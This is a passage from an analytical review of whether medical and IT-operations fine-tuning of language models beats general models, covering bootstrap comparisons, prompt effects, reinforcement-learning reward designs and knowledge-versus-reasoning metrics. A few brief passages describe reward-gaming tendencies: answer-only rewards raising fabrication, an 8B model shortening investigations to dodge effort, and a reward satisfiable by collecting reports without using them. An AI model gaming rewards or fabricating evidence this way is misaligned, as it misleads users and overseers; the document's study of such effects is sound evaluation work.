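1. Pair each medical model with the exact model from which its makers built it.
2. For each model separately, try up to 110 prompts on practice questions (11 formats combined with 10 sets of three solved examples) and keep the best.
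3. Give both models the test questions and calculate the difference in accuracy.
4. Draw a new set of the same size from the test questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. Do this 10,000 times.
5. Count a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero. Otherwise, count a tie.

The fourth step, the bootstrap, estimates how much the result depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Each comparison in the following table is between one medical model and its base model on one set of questions.

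| Questions and set-up | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no solved examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three solved examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no solved examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three solved examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
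| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Without fine-tuning, only BioMistral-7B consistently improved on its base model on the knowledge questions, and its scores were low in absolute terms.

The 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes represents 17 losses in only 30 comparisons. These comparisons used prompts with solved examples, which didn't fit alongside long notes, so they covered just three sets of questions. None of the three requires a diagnosis. In one, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage in a note, and in the other two it must say what an abbreviation stands for. The tests without solved examples are a little closer to diagnosis, because they include full notes from which the model must determine whether a patient has asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity.

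Many of the losses also reflect how the models answered rather than what they knew. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for instance, often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to answering with an option's letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while the win rate barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.2%. It seems fairer to conclude that the medical training usually made no difference than that it did harm.

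The wins may also be misleading. Clinical-Camel-70B won 87.5% of its comparisons on clinical notes when the prompt had no solved examples, and none when it had three. Its training data included conversations, while its base model, Llama 2 70B, had no training in following instructions. Clinical-Camel may therefore have won because it was better at giving the form of answer a question required, an advantage that disappeared once the examples showed that form.

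Medical training did best when the researchers fine-tuned both models in a pair on the same kind of questions. The medical models then won more than half of the comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none, but by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. The extra training on medical text may have given the models a slightly better starting point for exams, but the researchers found no consistent benefit for working with patients' notes. They fine-tuned small adapters rather than all the weights, so full fine-tuning might produce a different result.

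### How a shared prompt creates a winner

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same models and questions, but the way many developers had done it. They chose the best prompt for each medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. Without solved examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

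Changing only the prompt can reverse a comparison between a medical model and its base model. When each model used the prompt that worked best for it, with three solved examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of the comparisons on knowledge questions and lost 36.4%, counting only statistically significant differences. When the base model was given Clinical-Camel's prompt instead, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% and lost none. For one set of questions, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the solved examples and in whether asterisks or hash marks surrounded the word "Question". This formatting has no medical meaning, but each model did worse with the other's format.

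Ignoring chance has a similar effect because it counts statistical ties as wins or losses. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, won 62.5% of its comparisons without a significance test and 12.5% with one. Developers can make both mistakes in good faith, since they naturally spend more time finding a good prompt for their own model and can mistake a half-point lead for progress.

### Gains on exams and on hospital data

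Ren and colleagues tested 13 newer medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion weights, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Twelve beat their base models on average. The exception, a version of ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have had faulty weights. These models generally learned from more than medical articles. BioMed-R1's training, for example, combined fine-tuning on reasoning with reinforcement learning.

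Ren and colleagues also built MR-Bench, a test based on the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. The model receives a patient's diagnoses and history and must choose the missing medication or the right procedures from eight options, so the test measures treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. The table shows average accuracy on both kinds of test, with the base model's score first.

| Medical model | Base model | Eight question sets | MR-Bench |
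|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
| AlphaMed-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 59.0% | 28.5% → 37.1% |
| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 61.3% | 28.5% → 39.7% |
| None | Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 43.6% |

Ren and colleagues report relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B, or 7.6 and 9.8 percentage points. These are much better results than Jeong and colleagues found for the earlier models, but Ren and colleagues report no significance tests. Several of the medical models had also trained on practice questions from the same exams. AlphaMed's training set, for instance, came entirely from MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the eight question sets.

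Qwen3-8B, which had no specialised medical training, scored higher than every medical model on both averages. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model half the size of most of the medical ones, scored 62.5% on the eight question sets, ahead of BioMed-R1-8B. On these averages, a team would have gained more by waiting for Qwen3 than by spending a year specialising Llama 3.1. Qwen3's lead may come from better medical knowledge as well as better reasoning.

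One of the eight question sets, on diagnosing rare diseases, is an important exception. On that set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5% and Qwen3-8B 77.8%, while BioMed-R1-8B scored 83.5% and two other medical models 83.9%. Medical training may still be worthwhile for uncommon conditions that general training covers thinly, but one set of multiple-choice questions is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Exam gains did not reliably predict gains on MR-Bench, where MedGemma-4B lost 10 points despite its better exam scores. HuatuoGPT-o1 gained 8.8 points when built on Llama 3.1 but only 0.6 when built on the stronger Qwen2.5, so medical training and a better base model seem to be substitutes. All nine medical models built on Llama showed relative improvements of between 23% and 52%, although their training differed widely. Such a uniform gain may have a simple cause, such as the Llama models handling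 questions with several correct answers badly, but Ren and colleagues didn't test this. The best small models still scored far below GPT-5, which scored 64.1%.

### Textbooks or patient records

The mismatch between exams and hospital data could come from the training material. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* by fine-tuning two base models on different mixtures of textbook and clinical data, all with the same total number of tokens. The textbook data contained facts that weren't about particular patients, such as definitions and textbook passages. The clinical data contained exam questions about individual patients and hospital records from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV. The records included only what staff knew at each stage of a patient's stay.

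| Test | Model | Before training | Textbook data | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| MedQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Main diagnosis from hospital records | Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Main diagnosis from hospital records | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 55% | 72% |

Clinical and textbook data were about equally useful for exam questions. On diagnosis from hospital records, clinical data raised Qwen's score by 11 points and Llama's by 16, while textbook data raised Qwen's by 4 and lowered Llama's by 1. A mixture with only a quarter clinical data did as well as clinical data alone, with scores of 83% for Qwen and 73% for Llama.

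The clinically trained models did better on hospital records partly because the task was familiar. The test records, like the training data, came from MIMIC-III and used the same staged format, so these models had practised this kind of task and the others had not. A separate test with Qwen reduces the effect of familiarity by asking for a disease from a list of symptoms. For typical symptoms, accuracy was 30.2% after textbook training and 35.1% after clinical training. For unusual symptoms, it was 24.4% and 28.3%. Textbook training was better for giving the symptoms of a named disease (64.7% against 57.7%). Practice at reasoning from findings to diseases therefore seems to help with diagnosis beyond the familiar format, though by less than the hospital test suggests.

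The results are also noisy. The scores on hospital records are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 patients per task. Llama's accuracy on the main diagnosis was 73% when a quarter of the training data was clinical, 60% when half was, and 76% when three-quarters was. The dip has no obvious medical explanation, so differences of several points between mixtures deserve little weight.

### Rewarding correct answers

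AlphaMed shows what reinforcement learning can do without any worked answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained two Llama 3.1 models on about 19,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers with reasoning. A program gave an answer a reward of 1 if it ended with the correct option in the required format, and 0 otherwise. It then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

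advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

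The results allow a comparison between the effects of training and model size. MedXpertQA is a harder test of specialist reasoning, and its questions were not used in training.

| | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reinforcement learning | 87.5% | 32.6% |

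On both tests, medical training helped the small model about as much as switching to a model almost nine times its size. On MedQA, the large model gained 8.4 points less from training than the small one did. This suggests that training and model size are partial substitutes, although the large model also had less room to improve. On the harder MedXpertQA questions, the large model gained slightly more from training than the small one, by 2.1 points, which is evidence against the idea that medical training helps only weak models.

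It's less clear what the models learned. Liu and colleagues also trained the 8B model on just 1,200 MedQA questions, and its MedQA score rose by 15.5 points. In another test, they trained only on questions that the base model had already answered correctly in all five attempts, and the resulting model still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA. New medical facts can hardly explain that result, so the training probably taught the model to use what it already knew, for example by reasoning in steps before it answered. The published table suggests that the Llama base models did not receive a step-by-step prompt, so a better prompt might have produced part of the gain. Liu and colleagues doubt that high scores on these tests demonstrate real reasoning.

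Later studies support the result itself. AlphaMed scored 7.5 points higher than its base model in Ren and colleagues' tests, and it was the best of the specialised medical models compared in *G3PO* (2026). However, its accuracy on a Chinese test of clinical cases was 29.4%, compared with 42.5% for its base model.

### Rewarding the investigation

Rewarding only the final answer can increase fabrication while barely changing accuracy. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a model that looks up evidence before answering medical questions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 69.6% after fine-tuning to 75.1% and cut its fabrication rate from 16.5% to 4.7%. Without the rewards for staying faithful to the evidence, accuracy was almost the same, at 74.8%, but the fabrication rate rose to 28.5%.

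Rewarding individual steps can also improve accuracy. In *FaithMed* (2026), reinforcement learning with such rewards added 9.2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 8.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. When the models had already been fine-tuned, it added 6.1 and 5.3 points.

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, applied reinforcement learning to something much closer to a doctor's work. Their model, which has 8 billion weights and can read images, investigates published cases of rare diseases. It interviews a simulated patient, chooses examinations and tests, consults specialists and searches the literature, typically making 20 to 30 decisions before it gives a diagnosis. For cases with images, the reward for the diagnosis is

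R = d × (0.10 + 0.90√c)

where d is the credit for a correct diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and c is the share of the available image records for which the model obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however many reports the model collects.

After fine-tuning on consultations written by larger models, the model diagnosed about 25% of 2,500 cases correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 37.1%. When success also required at least half of the supporting test evidence, the model succeeded in 32.5% of cases, 6.8 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a current frontier model. The 12-point gain over fine-tuning is more informative, because the same model made the diagnoses before and after reinforcement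 learning.

Physicians reviewed 200 of the cases the system had diagnosed correctly and gave 83% of them a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis. This is encouraging, but the reward only checks that the model obtained a report, so a model could collect every report and still ignore their contents.

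## Training on IT operations data

Training could matter more in IT operations than in medicine, because a company's service names, log formats and past failures are rarely public. Logs are also particularly unlike ordinary text. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) explain that logs mix natural language with identifiers and code, and that the most informative messages are often rare. Some companies also can't send telemetry to an outside provider, so they can use only models they run themselves. Ma, Yang and Chen identify two obstacles to training: labelled data are scarce, and a trained model can go out of date because log formats change as the software changes.

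Training has nevertheless produced some of the largest reported gains in root cause analysis. These gains are much smaller on systems that didn't supply the training data, which suggests that the models partly learned the details of particular systems rather than how to diagnose faults.

### From incident reports to causes

The first large study took place at Microsoft. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, collected more than 40,000 incidents and fine-tuned four versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with 6.7 to 175 billion weights. They trained the models on 35,820 incidents to write the root cause from the title and summary given when the incident was first reported, then tested them on later incidents.

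In one incident, a customer couldn't attach a virtual machine on a private network to a Microsoft product because the connection timed out. The recorded cause was that the product doesn't support attaching a private machine directly to a public workspace. A model would be unlikely to work out that restriction by reasoning alone, but it could learn it from earlier incidents.

Fine-tuning raised the best model's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with the engineers' wording, from 1.35 to 4.24 out of 100. This is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because RoBERTa, a much older kind of model with 125 million weights, scored 4.21 after fine-tuning by repeating vague statements. It gave only 160 different answers to 2,621 incidents.

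The researchers therefore asked 25 engineers to rate suggestions for incidents they had handled themselves. For each GPT model, the engineers chose the best of five suggestions and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. The GPT models' ratings averaged between 2.40 and 2.88, compared with 1.56 for RoBERTa's single suggestion. One engineer was impressed that a model had found a cause the team discovered only in its post-incident review. However, the engineers didn't rate the models without fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved the diagnoses.

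Nor is it clear whether training works better than retrieving past incidents, because Tran and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models they tested.

### Teaching the steps of a diagnosis

An incident report typically records the cause but not how the engineer found it. In *LogReasoner*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing steps. They collected 400 troubleshooting cases with flowcharts from the public manuals of Huawei and H3C, two makers of network equipment, and had GPT-4o write reasoning for some public logs. GPT-4o then turned this material into general plans. One plan, for a device that rejects a traffic rule because it lacks hardware resources, is to identify the resource, check its use, delete unnecessary rules and try again.

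After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these plans, the model attempted practice problems and was fine-tuned again on its correct solutions. When a solution was wrong, GPT-4o found the first mistake and rewrote the reasoning from that point. The wrong and rewritten solutions were then paired for preference optimisation.

The root-cause test is much simpler than OpenRCA. The model reads a log from a Huawei device and chooses one of five kinds of error, such as a communication failure. All the models in this table had the same three examples in their prompts.

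| Model | Switches | Routers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's reasoning | 38.4% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LogReasoner training | 54.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 26.8% |

Before training, the Llama model averaged 19%, no better than random guessing among five categories (20%). To test the value of the reasoning steps, Ma and colleagues trained it only on logs and their correct categories. Its average accuracy rose to about 33%, 17.5 points below the 51% it reached with the full method. The correct categories alone therefore account for about 14 of the 32 points gained. Some of those 14 points may come from learning how the dataset's makers sorted errors into categories, but the reasoning steps seem to have taught the model something beyond that.

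Leaving out the general plans but keeping the later training lowered accuracy by 26 points, more than leaving out all the reasoning did. This result is harder to interpret. One possible reason is that the later training uses the model's own correct solutions, and a model that was not trained on the plans may produce fewer good ones.

### Rewarding the right answer

In *ThinkFL*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to small models that use tools to search telemetry. They first tested Llama 3.2 3B in two existing scaffolds, mABC and RCAgent, where it named the right component first in 2.7% and 11.0% of failures. With the same tools, Qwen-2.5-Plus, a stronger general model, did so in 34.2% and 22.1%.

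The researchers examined 50 failures that the small model had misdiagnosed in both scaffolds. In mABC, the model had retrieved the evidence about the true cause in 42 of the 50 but chosen something else. Its second choice was often right, so part of the problem was the order of its answers. Across the whole test, the true component was among its first two answers in 22.3% of failures.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on records of tool use written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and applied reinforcement learning with the GRPO method. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it ranked the true component first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The 8B model's average reward fell during training, and its answers became shorter as it avoided long investigations. The 3B model's reward stayed at about 0.38. A similarly simple reward had worked for AlphaMed on medical exam questions,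 but those questions supply all the findings and only a few possible answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained ThinkFL in three stages, first to call tools correctly, then to explore more widely, and finally to rank the causes. The reward also took account of the reasoning and penalised invented evidence. They report that ThinkFL located failures more accurately than much larger models on six datasets, and more than ten times faster.

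*OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) combined reinforcement learning with a growing collection of notes. It used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights in three roles, which find the time, reason and component of a failure. During training, a diagnosis scored 5 points if correct and 0 if wrong, and a larger model also rated the reasoning. After each correct diagnosis, the agent wrote a note linking the symptoms to what it had learned, which it could retrieve in later cases.

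The researchers tested the two kinds of learning separately on OpenRCA. The percentages correspond to these numbers of solved failures out of 133:

| Version of OpsAgent | Failures solved | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no notes | 11 | 8.3% |
| Training only | 14 | 10.5% |
| Notes only | 17 | 12.8% |
| Training and notes | 22 | 16.5% |

Changing the weights alone led to three more solved failures, and the notes led to six more. These differences are too small to rank the two methods confidently. Input preparation clearly mattered more, because the full system solved only three failures when the researchers replaced its text descriptions of the telemetry with the original data.

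The training and test sets were a random split of failures from the same three systems. OpsAgent improved only modestly, even though it had trained on the systems it was tested on and its notes could include the names of components that failed again.

OpsAgent also handled 10,492 live incidents at the computer maker Lenovo over 53 days, and engineers confirmed 84% of its diagnoses. It was right in 97% of routine incidents, such as full disks, which made up about 70% of the total. It was right in 54% of the rest, even with up to three retries. Luo and colleagues observed that it later solved some types of failure that it could not solve at first. There was no untrained version for comparison, and the incident tickets contained more information than OpenRCA's questions, so the contribution of training is unknown.

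### OpsLLM and GPT-5.2 on the same faults

The largest reported gain comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpsLLM*. Their model with 32 billion weights correctly diagnosed 79.0% of 300 unseen faults, compared with 8.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and 10.3% for GPT-5.2.

The faults came from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that researchers often use for such experiments. To produce them, He and colleagues caused problems in the shop, such as an overloaded processor or lost network packets, and recorded which component they had disturbed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 596 examples from the shop and 14,431 questions and answers from manuals, websites and programmers' forums. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,538 more faults in the shop.

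In the first stage of reinforcement learning, an answer could earn eight points:

- one for the required format;
- one for the right level of the system;
- one for the right component;
- up to five for the quality of the reasoning.

An answer earned credit for an item only if it had passed the earlier ones. An answer with the right format and level but the wrong component earned 2/8, while a correct answer with a reasoning score of four earned 7/8. The second stage added the type of fault to the scored items. A small model trained on another 1,615 faults scored the reasoning. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human experts, although the experts checked examples from its training data.

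"Unseen" means that the 300 test faults were not in the training data. They came from the same shop as the training faults, and the researchers caused and recorded them in the same way. OpsLLM, unlike GPT-5.2, had therefore been trained on many examples of this task on this system.

Every model received the same prepared summary of the telemetry, along with lists of the possible components and fault types, and had to choose one of each. Knowing the component names in advance can't explain much of the gap, because the names were in the prompt. But training could still have taught OpsLLM how services in the shop depend on one another, which faults occur there and what they usually look like.

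The scoring may explain more, because an answer had to match the recorded component, fault type and level exactly. A service such as the checkout usually runs as several copies, called pods. If one copy fails, the fault is at pod level, and if all the copies fail, it is at service level. An answer that named the checkout service when only one copy had failed scored zero.

General models often named the right component but the wrong level. In a separate test of 150 faults in the shop, three of them named the right component in less than 42% of cases, and they gave the wrong level in 66–100% of those cases. A model that named the right component in 42% of cases and got the level wrong in 66% of those would score about 14% under the stricter rule.

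Eight recent general models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, all scored between 10.0% and 11.7% on the 300 faults, which also suggests a shared obstacle. The same eight ranged from 7.7% to 27.4% on AIOps 2025, the set of faults from another online shop. If the 300 faults mainly tested reasoning, scores on them should have varied more.

Choosing the level is still part of a useful diagnosis, because an engineer restarts one copy for some faults and replaces a whole machine for others. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 lacked the judgement to do this or just didn't know how the researchers assigned the levels. Scoring the components without the levels, or giving GPT-5.2 a few solved examples from the shop, would help to distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues report neither for this comparison.

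Answer format can greatly affect scores on such tests. Zhiyu2.0-32B, another model trained for IT operations, scored 99.2% on He and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions but only 8.6% on OpsEval, an outside set of operations questions. A gap that large is probably due more to the format of the model's answers than to its knowledge.

### Learning to diagnose or learning the system

LogReasoner and OpsLLM both allow a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar systems. Each cell in this table gives accuracy before and after training. The two rows of tests differ in difficulty, so only the gain within each cell is directly meaningful.

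| Trained model | On the kind of system used in training | On another kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| LogReasoner, 8B | 19.0% → 50.8% (switches and routers) | 27.9% → 35.4% (security devices) |
| OpsLLM, 7B | 4.0% → 41.3% (Online Boutique) | 4.4% → 12.9% (AIOps 2025) |
| OpsLLM, 14B | 4.3% → 56.0% (Online Boutique) | 4.7% → 21.1% (AIOps 2025) |
| OpsLLM, 32B | 8.7% → 79.0% (Online Boutique) | 6.0% → 32.3% (AIOps 2025) |

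The gains on unfamiliar systems are 23–37% as large as those on familiar ones. OpsLLM-32B's lead over GPT-5.2 also shrinks, from 68.7 points to 10.7. GPT-5.2 scored twice as high on AIOps 2025 as on Online Boutique, so the lead didn't shrink simply because the test was harder. Most of OpsLLM's lead therefore seems to depend on familiarity with Online Boutique and with the researchers' labels.

Some of the training did carry over. OpsLLM-32B still beat all the general models on AIOps 2025, where the best of them scored 27.4%. On 50 faults in Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system, OpsLLM-14B scored 32%, 10 points more than its base model, a difference of only five faults. These gains may not be entirely due to better diagnosis. The tests asked for a similar kind of answer, and learning to give the level correctly will help a model on any system. AIOps 2025 may also resemble Online Boutique,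 since both are online shops.

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, FoundRoot scored 88.6% on GAIA, a dataset it had not trained on, so familiarity with the dataset can't explain the result. But there is no score for its base model on the same prompts, so the prepared input or an easy test could account for much of it.

OpsLLM's training helped larger models more. On the shop's faults, it added 37 points to the 7B model's score and 70 to the 32B model's. On AIOps 2025, the gains were 9 and 26 points. Size and training therefore reinforced each other here, whereas they partly substituted for each other in Lee and colleagues' preference training. All three OpsLLM base models scored close to zero before training, so they may already have differed in ability in ways that showed only once they had learned the format and labels.

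The public part of OpsLLM's training data helped less. The 32B model's OpsEval score rose from 76.8% to 88.7%, while the 7B model's rose from 66.1% to 66.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 84.5% without this training. These results fit the expectation that general models already know much of what public manuals contain.

A company that only needs to diagnose its own failures may want a model that has learned its particular system, but getting enough examples is difficult. In a demonstration shop, He and colleagues caused more than 3,000 faults and knew the cause of every one. A company can't freely cause faults in a system its customers are using. It could use a test copy, but it may have to repeat the work whenever the system changes substantially.

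## Measuring knowledge and reasoning separately

A test score can't show whether GPT-5.2 reasoned badly about the faults in Online Boutique or just lacked information that OpsLLM had learned. Medical scores have the same limitation. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a 62-year-old man who developed a fever and a cough a week after entering hospital with a stroke. Llama-3.3-70B worked out that he had probably caught pneumonia in hospital but named the wrong bacterium. An exam would give this answer no credit, although the model got two of the three steps in the experts' solution right and lacked only a fact about which bacterium is most common. In another case, a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

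The distinction between knowledge and reasoning matters because engineers can supply a missing fact through retrieval or training, while poor reasoning may require a better base model.

### Scoring each step of an answer

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING* (2025) introduced a separate score for each ability. GPT-4o first splits a model's written reasoning into steps s₁ to sₜ.

The reasoning score, Information Gain, measures how much the steps help to predict the correct answer. A separate model, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question Q and the first i steps. It then assigns a probability to the correct answer A*, which has N tokens:

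Pᵢ = P(A*₁ | Q, s₁…sᵢ) × … × P(A*_N | Q, s₁…sᵢ)

The researchers convert this probability to perplexity, normally defined as PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N). A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

ΔI = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

For the Knowledge Index, GPT-4o turns the medical fact in each step into a question, looks up the answer in textbooks and judges whether the step agrees with that answer. The index is the share of steps that agree.

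Here is an invented example for the man with painful urination, assuming that the correct answer is a single token:

| Step | Probability of "chlamydia" | Perplexity | Gain | Fact correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.10 | 10 | – | – |
| 1. White cells without bacterial growth suggest an organism that a routine culture misses | 0.25 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 2. Rheumatoid arthritis, the mother's illness, is an autoimmune disease | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
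| 3. Chlamydia is a virus, so a routine culture misses it | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | No |

Information Gain is (6 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 2.7, and the Knowledge Index is 2/3, or 67%. The second step is true but adds no information. Chlamydia is a bacterium, so the third step is false, even though it adds information.

### Two small models after medical training

The researchers trained two models, each with 7 billion weights, on about 40,000 medical questions. One was the general Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained, mainly on mathematics and code, to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Supervised fine-tuning used questions with worked reasoning, and reinforcement learning used the same questions with only the answers. The table shows averages over five sets of medical questions.

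| Model and training | Accuracy | Information Gain | Knowledge Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, SFT | 38.07% | 2.249 | 56.49 |
| Distilled model, SFT then RL | 31.48% | 2.309 | 54.29 |
| General model, SFT | 52.79% | 2.347 | 63.40 |
| General model, SFT then RL | 60.02% | 2.348 | 64.23 |

After fine-tuning, the distilled model scored 14.7 points below the general model. Reinforcement learning then raised the general model's score and lowered the distilled model's, widening the gap to 28.5 points. The researchers conclude that the general reasoning ability of R1-distilled models does not transfer effectively to medicine. The paper's text gives 54.06% for the best model, but the five scores in its table average 60.02%.

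The scores suggest that the distilled model's main weakness was knowledge. Its Knowledge Index was 7 to 10 points lower than the general model's, while its Information Gain was at most 4% lower.

Fine-tuning alone raised the general model's Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 63.4 but lowered its Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22. Reinforcement learning alone raised both, to 60.2 and 0.42. These Information Gain values are much lower than those in the table, apparently because they cover only three of the five question sets. The 0.22 matches the average for MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA.

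The rise in knowledge is surprising because reinforcement learning used no textbooks or worked answers. The researchers think this training taught the model to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false facts. In one question about hearing loss after chemotherapy, the fine-tuned model chose the drug carboplatin and incorrectly explained how it works. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly chose cisplatin. This fits the AlphaMed experiments, in which rewards seemed to help a model use what it already knew.

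### Problems with the scores and the comparison

Information Gain depends heavily on the length of an answer. When the gains are added up, every intermediate perplexity cancels out, which leaves

ΔI = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

In the invented example, this is (10 − 2) / 3. A model that reaches the same conclusion in twice as many steps therefore gets half the score. Fine-tuning on long worked answers tends to make a model write more, and the researchers observe that the fine-tuned model added redundant steps. About 1.8 times as many steps would be enough to explain the whole fall from 0.39 to 0.22, so the model may have become more long-winded without reasoning any worse.

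A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the two models differed in their pretraining as well as in whether they had learned from R1. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING* describes them as sharing a backbone, but DeepSeek's model card lists the distilled model's base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extensive further training on mathematics. Either that training or learning from R1 could explain the distilled model's weak medical knowledge. Even after medical fine-tuning, it got only 35.7% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%. DeepSeek also made a 14-billion-weight version from the general Qwen2.5-14B, which would allow a cleaner test.

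The researchers also report that knowledge tracks accuracy more closely than reasoning does. On average scores, the Knowledge Index correlated with accuracy at 0.998, about 0.3 higher than Information Gain. Recalculating from the four rows of the table gives 0.99 for the Knowledge Index and 0.70 for Information Gain. Four points are too few to establish the difference, especially as they come from two starting models. Anything that differs between those two models, including their knowledge of mathematics, would also correlate with accuracy.

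Finally, the Knowledge Index relies on GPT-4o as a judge. Zhou and colleagues tested how well such judges agree with medical experts on 500 questions that had step-by-step solutions written by experts. When the judge had only the model's reasoning, the correlation between its scores and the experts' was between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the model being judged. When it also had the experts' solutions, the correlation rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. For the Knowledge Index, GPT-4o had textbook passages to check against, which are more useful than no reference but less specific than a solution to the question, so its reliability is probably between these two ranges.

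This evidence suggests that a small model trained heavily on mathematics and code was a poor starting point for medicine, which is a narrower conclusion than the researchers drew.

### Sorting questions into recall and reasoning

Another approach is to classify the questions instead of the answers. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier on MedXpertQA, whose makers had labelled each question as mainly about knowledge or reasoning. They applied it to 11 sets of medical questions and found that only 32.8% of the questions mainly required reasoning. High scores on these sets may therefore reflect recall of medical knowledge.

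A typical knowledge question asks which test to run on a sample from the eye of a patient with suspected rabies. A typical reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is wheezing, sweating and pale, with small pupils, and the model must choose a treatment.

| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step prompt | 56.9% | 40.7% |
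| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on medical reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |

General models that reason at length had their largest advantage on the reasoning questions. Compared with GPT-4o, o4-mini scored 4.0 points higher on knowledge and 10.4 points higher on reasoning. Medical fine-tuning also raised Llama's reasoning score more (6.4 points) than its knowledge score (3.6 points), so domain training does more than add facts.

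The fine-tuning result also qualifies the claim that R1's reasoning doesn't transfer to medicine. Thapa and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on the same questions and answers without R1's reasoning, and it scored 8.8 points lower on the reasoning questions. R1's style of reasoning can evidently help a small model when the worked examples are about medicine. With two other training sets, whose reasoning came from GPT-4o, including the reasoning made little difference or lowered the score.

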